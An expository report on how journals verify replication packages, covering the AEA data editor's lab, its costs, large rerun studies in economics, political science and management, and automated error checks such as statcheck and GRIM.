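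The archives had made data and code easier to find, but authors could deposit incomplete or broken packages without anyone noticing. Colliard and colleagues offer an economic explanation for why journals did not start checking sooner. A paper can appear in only one journal, while a reader can follow several, so journals compete harder for authors than for readers. Preparing a package takes authors time and exposes their mistakes. A journal that asks for less work can therefore attract papers from its rivals, and in their model all journals end up with lower standards than is best for readers.

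Few authors shared data or code when the *Journal of Financial Economics* encouraged it but did not require it. Only 67 of the journal's 1,347 papers from 2010 to 2020 had either on its website. Editors of the top three finance journals considered stricter rules in 2010 but did not adopt them, partly because they feared losing the best papers to economics journals. Colliard and colleagues found no sign that senior or highly cited authors were less willing to share, but so few authors shared at all that this is only weak evidence against the editors' fear.

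The *American Economic Review* faced less risk, because publishing there helps an economist's career so much. In 2018 the AEA appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University as its first data editor. He set up the LDI Replication Lab there to test packages before publication.

### What authors submit

The lab's work usually starts after an editor conditionally accepts a paper. Authors then deposit a replication package, normally in the AEA's repository. *AEJ: Applied Economics* now asks for the package earlier, when authors resubmit a revised paper, according to the American Economic Association.

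The AEA policy of February 2026 requires the package to contain the raw data, unless they are already in a trusted archive or the authors cannot publish them. The package must also contain all the code, from the first cleaning step to the final tables, even if the raw data are missing. A README file explains where each dataset came from and how an outsider could get it, including the likely cost and waiting time. The README also lists the software, the expected running time and the program that produces each table or figure.

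### How the lab checks a package

Undergraduates do nearly all the reruns. Applicants need some experience with statistical software but do not have to be proficient programmers (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification*). They train on three cases. The first is a made-up article whose code needs an unlisted add-on. The second is a real article that lacks its data-cleaning code and the code for some figures. The third uses confidential Scandinavian records, so students must write a report without running anything.

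The Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Jira workflow*, the lab's manual, sets out the procedure for real papers:

1. A student reads the README and the paper, and checks whether the authors have identified every data source and supplied all the code. The student also works out whether the lab can get the data, software and computing power it needs.
2. If so, the student runs the code according to the authors' instructions. This almost always takes some debugging. If it takes too much, the lab sends the package back.
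3. The student compares each table and figure with the manuscript. The numbers should match to the last decimal unless the README explains why they will not.
4. The student writes a report that lists any discrepancies and describes what it took to run the code. A more experienced student reviews it, and then the data editor does.
5. The authors repair the package and, if the faults were serious, the lab checks it again, preferably with the same student.
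6. Once the data editor accepts the package, the paper goes to copy-editing and the deposit becomes its official version.

Students may not contact authors, who learn of problems only from the report. Computer science conferences such as EuroSys let evaluators and authors exchange messages throughout the evaluation. The AEA's approach tests the written instructions more strictly, because authors can't fill gaps in the README by answering questions. However, a small misunderstanding can lead to another round of review.

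The data editor can accept a package, accept it with minor changes, or require another full check. If the lab's findings cast doubt on the paper's results, the data editor and the journal's editor can discuss whether to return the paper to the editor or referees. This is extremely rare, and as of 2024 it had never led to a final rejection. Serious discrepancies may be uncommon, or authors may usually be able to correct them. Editors may also be reluctant to drop a paper they have already chosen, which Colliard and colleagues see as a reason to give the check to a separate data editor.

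### What the check does not judge

A student who reruns a package does not judge whether the statistical method suits the question or whether each variable measures what the paper claims. The student would report a match for the earlier script with the duplicated survey rows. But the AEA requires authors to deposit the raw files and the cleaning code, so the faulty merge would be in the public package, where a later reader could find it.

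Vilhuber and colleagues point out that a complete package makes such errors easier to find. They also believe that a check like theirs would have caught the problem in a *Journal of Finance* article before publication. The journal retracted the article two years after publishing it. Many errors still get past such checks. In *Nature*, Brodeur and many co-authors (2026) reproduced 85% of the economics and political science papers they tested, mostly from journals with data editors, but also found coding errors in some of them.

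### Volume, defects and delays

By late 2025 the lab had handled about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, according to the AEA Data Editor. The lab handles about 400 articles a year, and 201 undergraduates have worked there, each starting after about 20 hours of training.

About one in eight reports concerned *Papers and Proceedings*, a collection of short conference papers. For these packages, the Labor Dynamics Institute tells staff to check only that the deposit has the required descriptive information, so not every report describes a rerun.

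The two totals imply 1.6 reports per manuscript, but the counts may not be consistent over time. In April 2025, *Best Practices for Reproducible Science* (Vilhuber 2025) listed 2,389 manuscripts and 4,440 reports, or 1.9 per manuscript. If both sets of figures were right, the lab would have received about 400 more manuscripts by the end of the year but written only 30 more reports.

It is also hard to tell how many packages pass the first time. In one year covered by the 2022 article, the lab received 529 requests for 415 manuscripts, so at least 301 manuscripts had only one request that year. Vilhuber and colleagues confirm that the vast majority need only one round, but they also write that most reports ask for improvements. Papers that need only one round have therefore usually needed repairs, and the share of packages with no faults must be well below the share that avoid a second check.

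The most common defects are ordinary. Authors leave out data citations or do not fully explain how to access the data. Their code tries to save files in folders that do not exist, or needs add-ons that the README does not list. A surprising number of packages lack a significant part of the code, whether for an appendix, data cleaning or the main analysis. Some authors also do work by hand that a program could do, such as copying results into tables or drawing maps.

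A typical case spends 10 to 14 days with a student, and the median time to full acceptance was between four and six weeks in the AEA reports up to 2022. Individual papers can take much longer. The economist Seibold describes a paper on retirement in Germany that took six months, after the *American Economic Review* conditionally accepted it in June 2020. The lab could not start checking until Seibold submitted the package in August. The data editor asked for revisions in October, and the journal accepted the paper in December.

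### What a check costs

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) put the AEA's cost at about $750 per article, citing the data editor's 2022 report. That is about twice the average of $365 they give for ten leading economics journals.

The $750 is what the data editor's activities cost the AEA. Its budget pays for the students, for recent graduates who work there before starting a doctorate, and for graduate students' stipends and health insurance. Cornell contributes tuition waivers and all the computing time, so the full cost is probably higher. Student wages seem to be a small part of the $750. At the 2021 rate of $13.45 an hour, even ten hours of work would cost about $135. Much of the rest presumably pays for supervision, training and the review of reports.

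The $365 is a projection from Colliard and colleagues, who calculated what it would cost for one team to check every paper in the AEA's six main research journals and the other four top economics journals. They used costs from cascad, a French certification agency that two of them founded. The table shows their assumptions for 1,815 papers over three years and the totals calculated from those assumptions.

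| Item | Assumption | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs, including equipment, administration and part of the editors' salaries | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Labor | 10 hours per paper at €15 an hour | €272,000 |
| Computing | €11 per paper | €20,000 |
| Access to data that authors cannot share | 50 datasets at €5,000 each | €250,000 |
| Total | 1,815 papers | €592,000 |

Dividing the total by 1,815 gives €326 per paper, or about $365. The number of datasets comes from a simple model in which 40% of papers each use one of 50 restricted datasets at random. For n papers, the expected number of different datasets is 50 × [1 − (49/50)^(0.4n)], which is almost exactly 50 when n is 1,815. Each extra paper then adds only €161 for labor and computing, so the average cost falls as more journals share a team.

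Scale explains part of the gap between the two estimates. For the AEA's six research journals alone, the same model gives €452, or roughly $500 at the same exchange rate. The projection also has no separate item for training, and its figure of €5,000 per dataset is a rough guess. Neither estimate includes the time authors spend preparing and repairing their packages.

Journals could probably afford either amount. At $365 per paper, the AEA could cover the cost by raising its submission fee by about $26. A later version of the study, *The Economics of Computational Reproducibility* (Hurlin, Colliard and Pérignon, 2024), estimates that journals could halve the cost of verification by coordinating.

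Even so, the AEA Data Editor expects the AEA to cut the budget in the coming years. The current budget also cannot pay for checks at less prominent journals. About ten data editors from social science journals meet every month to agree on procedures, but they have no funding for this.

*Practical Training in Reproducible Methods for Undergraduates*, by Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard, proposes moving some of the work into university courses. Authors who plan to submit to journals would add their packages to a pool, and classes would check them and report back within two or three months. This might suit authors who have not yet submitted, but it would be slow for a paper awaiting publication. Vilhuber's 2022 article had warned that a course could not serve journals reliably all year round.

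The AEA has also begun to use AI at an earlier stage. Its August 2026 *Member Announcement* describes a partnership with Refine, an AI tool that looks for technical problems in papers that editors have asked authors to revise or are seriously considering for revision. Editors will not use it to judge a paper's importance or to screen all submissions.

### Papers with confidential data

Many economists work with tax records, company files or other data that they are not allowed to share. The share of empirical papers in the *American Economic Review* that were exempt from posting their data rose from 10% in 2005 to about 40% in 2015, according to Colliard and colleagues.

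The AEA policy still requires such papers' authors to publish their code, name the source of the data, preserve their files for at least five years and give reasonable help to anyone who tries to replicate the work. An offer to supply data on request is generally not enough if the authors themselves decide who gets them. The AEA can relax some of these rules in rare cases, but Vilhuber insists that authors must always describe how they and others can get access to the data.

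The lab can check more when it has the data. Some authors may give the data editor a private copy, and a student can then run the package as usual. Otherwise, the student can read the README and the code, check whether they cover every data source and result in the paper, and judge whether an outsider could apply for the data. But the student cannot find out whether the code runs or produces the published numbers.

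The AEA Data Editor's *AEJ Best Papers 2024 and replication packages* (2024) includes a prize-winning study of disability programs and financial distress that used confidential data. The lab ran only part of the study's replication package.

Another option is to find someone who already has access to the data. The American Economic Association's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires this person to download the package from the location the data editor provides, accept no code or instructions from the authors, and rely only on the README. The third party must also consider whether a stranger could find the data using the README, and must report any contact with the authors. Without these rules, an author could quietly help a colleague past a missing step. Vilhuber says the AEA arranges about a dozen such checks a year, or roughly 3% of the articles it handles.

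### Certification by cascad

In France, cascad does this as a regular service. It is a nonprofit agency funded by the national research center CNRS and several universities, and it was free to users in 2022. It gives certificates to individual researchers and checks papers for journals. In 2020 it did 21 checks for the AEA.

For confidential data, cascad works with CASD, a public center that gives approved researchers access to French government records. A reviewer at cascad checks that the authors' material meets the guidelines, runs their code on the data, compares the results with the paper and writes a report. The journal receives the report and doesn't need access to the data.

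Using one agency saves a lot of paperwork, because an agency that already has approval for a data source can use it to check papers from any journal. Colliard and colleagues found 134 articles from 2016 to 2020 that acknowledged using CASD data, spread across 91 journals. To check its own articles, each journal would have had to apply for access. Approval takes three to six months, and some of the data are open only to users in France.

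For restricted data, a check before publication may be the only one ever done, so readers have to trust the certifier. Vilhuber suggests that this trust could rest partly on shared methods and partly on run records, signed by the computing center, that show how it produced the output.

### The 1,000-test study in finance

In a finance study, *Reproducibility of Empirical Results*, Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues (2022) examined more than 1,000 results from 168 international research teams that had all used the same data to study the same six questions. They ran the teams' code on that raw data and got exactly the same results only 52% of the time.

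Missing raw data cannot explain these failures, although it was a major obstacle in the audits of journal archives. The 52% counts only exact matches, so it does not mean that nearly half of the results were wrong. A small difference in a late decimal place might not affect the answer to the research question.

Teams with better coding skills and teams that put in more effort had higher success rates. The later version of the study, *Computational Reproducibility in Finance*, adds that researchers were overconfident about whether their own work was reproducible. A journal therefore has good reason to run the code itself, even when the authors believe it works.

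## The rerun of 110 economics and political science papers

The *Nature* project, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, gives the clearest measurement of how often coding errors get past a journal's checks. Its teams reran the code behind 110 papers, looked for errors in it and tried other ways of analyzing the data.

The Institute for Replication, which the economist Abel Brodeur founded in 2021, led the project. *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust* (Klemin, 2025), an article published by one of the institute's funders, traces Brodeur's interest in replication to his master's thesis on smoking bans. He ran 1,000 regressions, and 950 showed no effect. Yet many highly cited papers on smoking bans reported dramatic effects, often from the same data.

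### Replication games

The 110 papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, appeared in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. All 12 journals require authors to publish their data and code, and nine also have someone rerun the code. About 77% of the papers came from those nine, according to *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), an earlier draft of the study.

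The institute's board recruited researchers to check 27 of the papers. Teams at replication games, one-day events for researchers and graduate students, checked the other 83. Organizers group participants into teams of three to five people from the same subfield. About three weeks before the event, each team receives a shortlist of around five papers, picks one and studies its replication package. Nearly all teams keep working after the event, and they submit a standard report in the following months. The institute sends the report to the paper's authors and later publishes it with any reply.

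The Institute for Replication's *Games & Events* page lists 85 games so far, in more than 25 countries. The institute hopes that frequent checks will also discourage authors from reporting only their most favorable analysis. One of the funder's staff told Klemin that a 50% chance of being checked would greatly reduce the temptation. In 2024 the institute was checking about a quarter of the empirical papers in its chosen economics journals. It is still unclear whether authors have changed their behavior.

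### Reproducible papers with coding errors

Each team scored its paper on a ten-point scale. A score of 10 means the package contains everything from the raw data onward and reproduces the published results. A score of 5 means the final dataset and analysis code reproduce the published results, but the raw data are missing. Just over 85% of the papers received one of these two scores, and the *Nature* project counts them as computationally reproducible. The rest lacked some data or code, or had code that failed or gave different results. Teams tested only the claims they chose to study, so a paper could pass even if another of its tables was wrong.

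The teams found coding errors in 26 of the 110 papers, or 24%, which the article rounds to 25%. This count leaves out trivial faults such as broken file paths. Some papers had errors in more than one part of the analysis.

| Part of the analysis | Papers with an error |
|---|---|
| Control variables | 10 |
| Sample or observations | 8 |
| Main explanatory variable | 5 |
| Outcome variable | 4 |
| Estimation | 2 |
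| Inference (standard errors and tests) | 2 |
| Other | 5 |

At most 16 papers failed the reproducibility check. Even if all 16 had coding errors, at least 10 other papers with coding errors passed. The true number is probably higher, since there is no reason to think that every failed paper had a coding error.

Errors were more common in economics (26%) than in political science (16%), perhaps because economists' packages contain more code. With only 31 political science papers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

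### Why an exact rerun passes the major errors

Many of the errors did not change a paper's conclusions, but the article describes several that it considers major, including large-scale duplication of observations, as in the earlier survey example. Rerunning the code would not have revealed any of these major errors, because the same faulty code produced the published tables.

Another was that the treatment variable, which records who received the program or policy under study, was mislabeled for many or all observations. Suppose a program raises an outcome by 0.20, and half the people in the data took part. If the code swaps the labels for everyone, the estimate becomes −0.20. If it swaps them for a random 20% of people, the estimate shrinks to about 0.12 because each group contains some members of the other.

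A third error the teams found was a difference-in-differences model that lacked some of the necessary terms. Such a model compares the change over time in a group subject to a policy with the change in a group that is not. Suppose the average outcome rises from 10 to 14 in the first group and from 6 to 8 in the second. The estimated effect of the policy is (14 − 10) − (8 − 6) = 2. To get this answer, the regression needs a term for the group, a term for the period and a term for the two combined. If an analyst leaves out the group term, the regression gives 14 − 8 = 6, which wrongly includes the gap of 4 that existed before the policy.

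Some code also used a different model or estimator than the article described. Only someone who compares the code with the methods section will notice this.

In 23 cases, teams also recoded an analysis, usually in different statistical software. They found major differences in 3 of these cases and minor ones in 10. One further team only switched to another version of the original software and got noticeably different estimates.

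### Errors that the teams could not see

The 25% figure is probably too low. The teams may have overlooked some errors, and many packages lacked the raw data or the code that cleaned them. The article gives inconsistent figures for the share of packages with both, about 30% in the main text and about 45% in the methods section. Either way, most packages were incomplete. Suppose 20 of 100 papers had a mistake in the cleaning code. If only 45 of the 100 packages included that code and the raw data, the teams could expect to find at most about 9 of the 20 mistakes.

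A later project by the institute shows how much can go wrong in these early steps. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data. They found coding errors in 43%. Many were minor, but about a quarter of all the articles had at least one coding or reporting problem that could affect the estimates or their interpretation.

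The 43% is not a corrected version of the 25%. Psychologists may make different mistakes from economists, and the psychology teams followed a standard protocol, while the teams in the *Nature* project had more freedom in how they spent their time. The psychology project also counted some code that would not run because files were missing. Some of its packages seemed to have changed after publication, so it was hard to tell whether a discrepancy was there from the start.

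### Other reasonable analyses

The teams also tested robustness by changing one or more of the original analytical choices. They ran 2,695 reanalyses of estimates that had been statistically significant at the 5% level. In 72% of these, the new estimate was still significant and in the same direction. The table shows the rate for each kind of change, and one reanalysis can appear in several rows.

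| What the team changed | Reanalyses | Still significant, same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Control variables | 973 | 78% |
| Sample, such as excluding outliers | 966 | 64% |
| Estimation method | 348 | 76% |
| Main explanatory variable | 160 | 78% |
| Method for calculating standard errors | 121 | 74% |
| Outcome variable | 96 | 45% |
| Weights | 66 | 74% |
| New data added | 370 | 87% |

Results held up least often, in 45% of reanalyses, when teams changed the outcome variable, for example by taking its logarithm or sorting it into categories. A rate this low is what one would expect if authors had tried several definitions of the outcome and reported the one that gave a significant result. But some of these changes also discard information. Splitting a normally distributed outcome into high and low halves typically cuts the t-statistic by about a fifth, so an estimate with a t-statistic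 of 2.3 would fall to about 1.8 and lose its significance even if the effect were real. The 45% is also uncertain because it comes from only 96 reanalyses, all of them in economics.

The 87% rate for new data measures replicability and is far above the 50% to 66% in earlier projects that repeated experiments from psychology and other social sciences. But the new data could be as similar to the original data as a later wave of the same survey, which is an easier test than a fresh experiment.

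Effect sizes held up better than statistical significance. The median reanalysis gave an effect 99% as large as the original, but individual results varied more: 16% of the new estimates were at least double the original, 9% were half or less, and 6% changed direction. An effect can stay the same size and lose its significance if the standard error grows. For example, a 10% larger standard error reduces a t-statistic of 2.1 to 1.9.

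Results near the significance threshold were fragile. Brodeur and colleagues' 2024 draft looks at estimates that were significant at the 5% level but not at the stricter 1% level. In more than a quarter of reanalyses, these estimates were no longer significant even at the looser 10% level.

Nearly all the papers showed some of this fragility. The average paper lost significance in 29% of its reanalyses, but only three papers lost every significant result.

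### Results just past the threshold

If neither authors nor journals cared about statistical significance, the number of published t-statistics should change smoothly around 1.96. The *Nature* project found a sharp increase just above that value. The article calls this strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that significant results are more likely to be published. Specification search could also explain it, because an analyst who stops at the first version of the analysis with a t-statistic above 1.96 will often end up just above it.

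The increase was absent from the reanalyses. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost any change to an analysis moves t-statistics a little, which would blur a cluster whatever its cause. The imbalance between losses and gains is more informative. Roughly 750 reanalyses of significant results failed to confirm them, while only about 175 reanalyses of insignificant results produced a significant one. Part of this imbalance may come from reanalyses that dropped observations, which makes any effect harder to detect.

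### Experience and time

Six groups of analysts independently examined what predicted robustness, using questions set in advance. They agreed most clearly that teams with more coding experience found lower rates of robustness. The article suggests that experienced people are better at spotting fragile results. About half of the team members were graduate students, so the 72% robustness rate might have been lower if an expert team had checked every paper.

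In the project's survey, experienced teams were less likely than others to choose a paper because they doubted its results, which suggests that they did not pick weaker papers. They may have chosen harsher tests, however, which would also lower the rate without showing that they were better at finding real weaknesses.

Teams spent an average of 13 working days on a paper, with a standard deviation of 24. Brodeur and colleagues write that about half the teams worked for 5 to 20 days, most of the others for 25 to 85, and about 8% for more than 100. These shares would give an average above 15 days even if every team were at the bottom of its range, so the reported average may leave out the longest cases. The longest checks usually involved major coding errors or other serious problems, and several rounds of discussion with the original authors.

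The institute initially paid researchers $5,000 per study, according to Klemin, compared with about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's checks. The games now rely largely on volunteers, who become co-authors of the resulting study and say they want to learn about replication and meet other researchers.

### Choice of papers and checks

The papers came from leading journals that enforce rules on data and code, and papers with public data were overrepresented, so the article treats its 85% as a possible upper bound for the two fields. Most teams also chose their own paper. About a quarter said they had considered how long the results would take to reproduce, which probably favored simpler packages. Only 3.6% said they had picked a paper because they expected its main results to fail, so deliberate selection of weak papers probably didn't lower the rates much.

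Teams' freedom to choose their own checks is a bigger problem for the 72%. A team could try many reanalyses and report mainly those that made a result disappear, which is specification search in reverse. Some teams may have been tempted to do this because a failed check makes a more interesting report.

The institute has several safeguards. It tells teams that their goal is to test a paper, not to discredit it, matches them with papers in their own field, and asks them to plan their analyses in advance. But some teams wrote no plan, and nearly all the others departed from theirs, usually because they could not tell which checks were possible until they had studied the package. Brodeur and colleagues therefore say that none of the reanalyses should count as preregistered. A board member reviews each report before the authors see it, but mainly for tone and structure.

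The authors' right of reply is a stronger safeguard, because they know the analysis best and have good reason to object to an unfair test. About 95% of those contacted responded, and 30% of the respondents wrote a formal reply. Around two-thirds of team members said contact with the authors had improved their report, for instance by clarifying what a variable meant.

Disagreement remained over 23% of the papers, mostly about whether a reanalysis was valid. The share was above 75% among papers whose authors wrote a formal reply, so the overall figure may be low partly because some authors did not think it worth arguing. Authors sometimes disputed how much a coding error mattered, but after the discussions none still denied that it existed. The finding that about a quarter of the papers contained coding errors is therefore more secure than the 72% figure, which depends on what counts as a reasonable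 alternative.

### The *Management Science* study

Volunteers need much less time if they only rerun the code, as a larger project shows. For *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2023), Fišar, Greiner and colleagues recruited 733 people to test articles from the journal *Management Science*, which covers business fields from finance to marketing. The volunteers spent more than 6,500 hours assessing 459 articles, and the median reviewer needed four hours.

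In 2019 the journal began to require authors to disclose their data and code. Its editors check that each package is complete but do not compare the output with the article. When the volunteers had the necessary data, software and computing power, they reproduced all or most of the results in 95% of articles under the policy. But they could not get all the data for 29% of the articles, so the success rate for all articles under the policy was 68%. Before the policy, only 12% of authors supplied a package voluntarily, and the volunteers reproduced 55% of those they tested.

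The 95% is higher than the 85% in the *Nature* project, even though most of the economics and political science journals check the output themselves. But Fišar and colleagues accepted small differences in the results, left out articles with inaccessible data, and used the more favorable verdict when two people had assessed the same article. The two assessments agreed 86% of the time on whether an article was at least largely reproducible, so the result of even a simple rerun depends somewhat on who does it.

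For articles whose data outsiders could not get, the journal's code and data editor had begun to encourage authors to supply log files of their own runs. About half of these articles included logs for all their results. In 60% of the cases where the volunteers could not verify an article, its results were consistent with the logs. Comparing results with logs can catch a number that someone copied wrongly into a table, but the volunteers had to trust that the authors had run that code on the data they described.

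## Automatic checks of reported statistics: statcheck and GRIM

The volunteers who tested articles from *Management Science* often lacked the data they needed. Some errors can be found without the data, because the numbers printed in a paper have to agree with one another. Testing whether they do is called consistency screening, and software can do it for thousands of papers at a time. The two best-known tests, statcheck for p-values and GRIM for averages, come from psychology.

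### How statcheck recalculates a p-value

Psychologists usually report three numbers for a statistical test. The test statistic measures how far the data depart from what we would expect if there were no effect. The degrees of freedom depend mainly on the sample size. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a departure at least as large. The first two numbers determine the third, so anyone can recalculate the p-value and compare it with the reported one.

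Sacha Epskamp wrote the first version of statcheck, and Michèle Nuijten of Tilburg University has developed it since. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe its four steps:

1. The program converts an article to plain text.
2. It searches the text for results in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001", where 37 is the degrees of freedom.
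3. It recalculates each p-value, assuming a two-tailed test, which counts departures in both directions.
4. It compares the two p-values and flags any mismatch as an inconsistency. If only one of them is significant at the 5% level, the mismatch changes the verdict, and the program flags a "gross" inconsistency.

Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 1.98, p < .05. The correct p-value is about .058. Because the test statistic may have been rounded, its exact value could be anywhere from 1.975 to 1.985, but every value in that range gives a p-value above .057. The program therefore flags a gross inconsistency. It would not have flagged the result if the paper had reported t(28) = 2.0, because the exact value could then be as high as 2.05, which gives a p-value of .0498.

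A one-tailed test would halve the p-value from .058 to .029, and the report would be correct. Nuijten and colleagues therefore had statcheck accept such a result if "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appeared anywhere in the article.

A flag does not show which of the three numbers is wrong, or why. Nuijten gives two examples in *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, a podcast interview from the Association for Psychological Science. An author who types a t-value of 1.5 instead of 10.5 creates a huge mismatch, but the conclusion is still sound. Reporting a p-value of .06 as below .05 looks trivial, but may mean the author rounded it down to improve the chances of publication.

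Many errors leave these three numbers consistent with each other. In the earlier survey example with duplicated rows, the t-statistic of 2.36 matches the p-value below .05, so statcheck would pass the result.

### How GRIM tests an average

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) test. Suppose 25 people rate their mood with a whole number from 1 to 7. The sum of their ratings must be a whole number, and the mean is that sum divided by 25. A sum of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and a sum of 87 gives 3.48, so a mean of 3.47 is impossible.

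An impossible mean may have an innocent cause. If six people skipped the question, 19 ratings with a total of 66 would give 3.47, and the only error would be the reported sample size. Investigators also apply such tests to papers they suspect of fraud, but an impossible mean alone does not show intent.

GRIM loses power as the sample grows. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so the test would catch about 75% of wrong means with random endings. With 80 people it would catch only 20%, and with 100 or more it would catch none. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) gives the condition for GRIM to work as G/N > 10⁻ᴰ, where G is the smallest step between possible individual scores, N is the sample size and D is the number of decimals. If each person's score is the average of four whole-number answers, G is 0.25, and GRIM stops working at 25 people.

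Anaya extended the idea to standard deviations. Anaya used a computer to list the possible variances (squared standard deviations) for small samples, and found that they form repeating patterns and that each fits only certain means. Algebra gives a similar test. For n whole-number answers with mean m and standard deviation s, the sum of the squared answers is (n − 1)s² + nm². This must be a whole number, and it must be odd exactly when the sum of the answers is odd, because squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even.

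For example, suppose ten people give whole-number ratings with a mean of 3.50, so the ratings sum to 35. If the paper reports a standard deviation of 1.20, the exact value lies between 1.195 and 1.205, and the squares of the ratings must sum to between 135.35 and 135.57. No whole number falls in that range, so 1.20 is impossible. A standard deviation of 1.22 would require the squares to sum to 136, which is also impossible because whole numbers with an odd sum have squares with an odd sum. The closest possible values are 1.18 and 1.27.

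### Error rates in psychology

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It found readable tests in 16,695 of them.

| | Number checked | Inconsistent | Inconsistent in a way that changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 16,695 | 49.6% had at least one | 12.9% had at least one |
| P-values | 258,105 | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The rate for articles is much higher because the median article had 11 tests, any of which could contain an error. Error rates had stayed level or fallen since 1985.

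Errors that changed whether a result was significant affected 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant, compared with 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. Researchers may round p-values down on purpose, or may not double-check results they like. The difference may also arise because journals are more likely to publish a paper when an error makes its result significant. We can't tell from the printed numbers which of these explanations are right. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, cites a reanalysis by Daniël Lakens, who found that most of the mismatches were small. Rounding in the wrong direction, such as printing .059 as .05, accounted for only about 10% of the errors that made a result falsely significant.

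*The GRIM Test* covers a smaller sample of 260 recent articles from leading journals. Brown and Heathers could apply their test to only 71 of these. About half (36) had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. They requested the data behind 21 articles, and three articles needed extensive corrections.

### Gene names turned into dates

A similar check works on data files. When researchers open a list of genes in Excel, it may convert names that look like dates, so that the gene MARCH1 becomes "Mar-01". The damage can be permanent because another gene, MARC1, also becomes "Mar-01". Software can search for dates in a column that should contain only gene names.

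*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* describes a search of 35,175 Excel files from 18 journals, published between 2005 and 2015. The researchers opened every file their program flagged and confirmed errors in 987 files from 704 articles (19.6% of the articles with gene lists). They found ten false alarms. If each was one file, about 99% of the flags were correct.

The problem has continued despite the publicity. The naming authorities changed the human and mouse gene names that Excel was converting, but a follow-up, *Gene name errors*, found 1,544 vulnerable names across 104 groups of organisms. *Gene Updater*, a paper presenting a repair tool, looked at files that several journals published in June 2022 and found date errors in 28 of the 81 files that contained gene names. The search used an online list of affected journals, so the rate elsewhere may be lower.

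### How often a flag is wrong

statcheck's flags are less reliable, mainly because authors sometimes have good reason to print a p-value that does not match. Researchers who run many tests often raise their p-values to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. Other corrections deal with data that violate a test's assumptions. One of these, the Huynh-Feldt correction, reduces the degrees of freedom and so usually raises the p-value. Authors customarily print the corrected p-value next to the original degrees of freedom, and statcheck reports an error.

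In one paper by Schmidt, a psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern, statcheck flagged 18 results, of which 4 were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. In another of his papers, only 1 of 17 flags was right. Schmidt points out that a paper that wrongly leaves out a statistical correction will get a clean report.

Nuijten and colleagues had expected corrections to matter little, because only 0.3% of their articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction. Schmidt found it in 7.6% of about 800 papers in his own collection. The developers' reply, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), concedes that corrections are more common than they had estimated, but presents evidence that corrections do not explain the high overall error rate.

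The reply also puts statcheck's accuracy between 96.2% and 99.9%, depending on settings and assumptions. Using the same data, Schmidt calculated that only 60.4% of flags were correct and that statcheck caught only 51.8% of the inconsistent results. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The table shows counts reconstructed from Schmidt's figures and the low end of the developers' estimates.

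| | Actually inconsistent | Actually consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29 | 19 |
| Read but not flagged | About 5 | About 632 |
| Not read | About 22 | About 413 |

By this reconstruction, statcheck read 685 results and classified 661 of them correctly (96.5%). But it flagged 48 results, and 19 of those flags were wrong. Because few results are inconsistent, false alarms make up a large share of the flags even when their rate is low. Schmidt also counts errors in results that statcheck never read, while the developers' figures seem to cover only the results it did read.

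How many results statcheck misses depends on how authors report them. By its website's estimate, statcheck detects about 60% of the tests in typical psychology journals. It usually cannot read tables, and it misses a result if the author types a semicolon instead of a comma. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tried 187 short made-up examples and found many other gaps. The program also mistook some unfamiliar statistics for chi-square tests and recalculated their p-values on that basis. Böschen, who developed a rival extraction tool, concludes that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors. The examples show which formats cause trouble but not how common those formats are.

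### Public reports on 50,000 papers

In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers and began posting a report on each one to PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research. Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* quotes the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who was irritated to get an email about a comment on her paper that turned out to report zero errors. She said she would accept the process if the check were accurate 99% of the time, but not if it were accurate 90% of the time. But an author whose paper has been flagged needs to know the share of flags that are correct, not the overall accuracy, and that share can be far lower.

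The board of the German Psychological Society objected in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) that authors could not check or answer the statcheck reports before they became public on PubPeer, and that false alarms were hard to remove and could damage reputations. Because PubPeer was known for exposing forged data, Schmidt felt that authors could not tell whether someone was reminding them to type more carefully or accusing them of misconduct.

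In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, Hartgerink (2016) replied that authors received an email and could comment on their reports, although only after publication. In his view, the reports were part of open scientific debate, and peer review had failed to catch these errors. He mentioned a group of authors who had found real mistakes in their paper through a report, which one of them called a "great service". According to Motherboard, some researchers with clean reports shared them on Twitter.

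Hartgerink also admitted that an early version of statcheck had misread one type of result in 151 of 50,845 papers. He was rescanning all the articles with a newer version and planned to post corrections. Schmidt wrote in May 2017 that even demonstrably wrong comments were still uncorrected.

The critics had the better case on procedure. Hartgerink said that someone should always check a flag by hand, but he published the flags before anyone had checked them. Sending them privately to authors first would have caught many of the false alarms and still led to corrections. As another safeguard, a Retraction Watch reader suggested scanning 1,000 articles, fixing any faults found, and repeating with ever larger batches.

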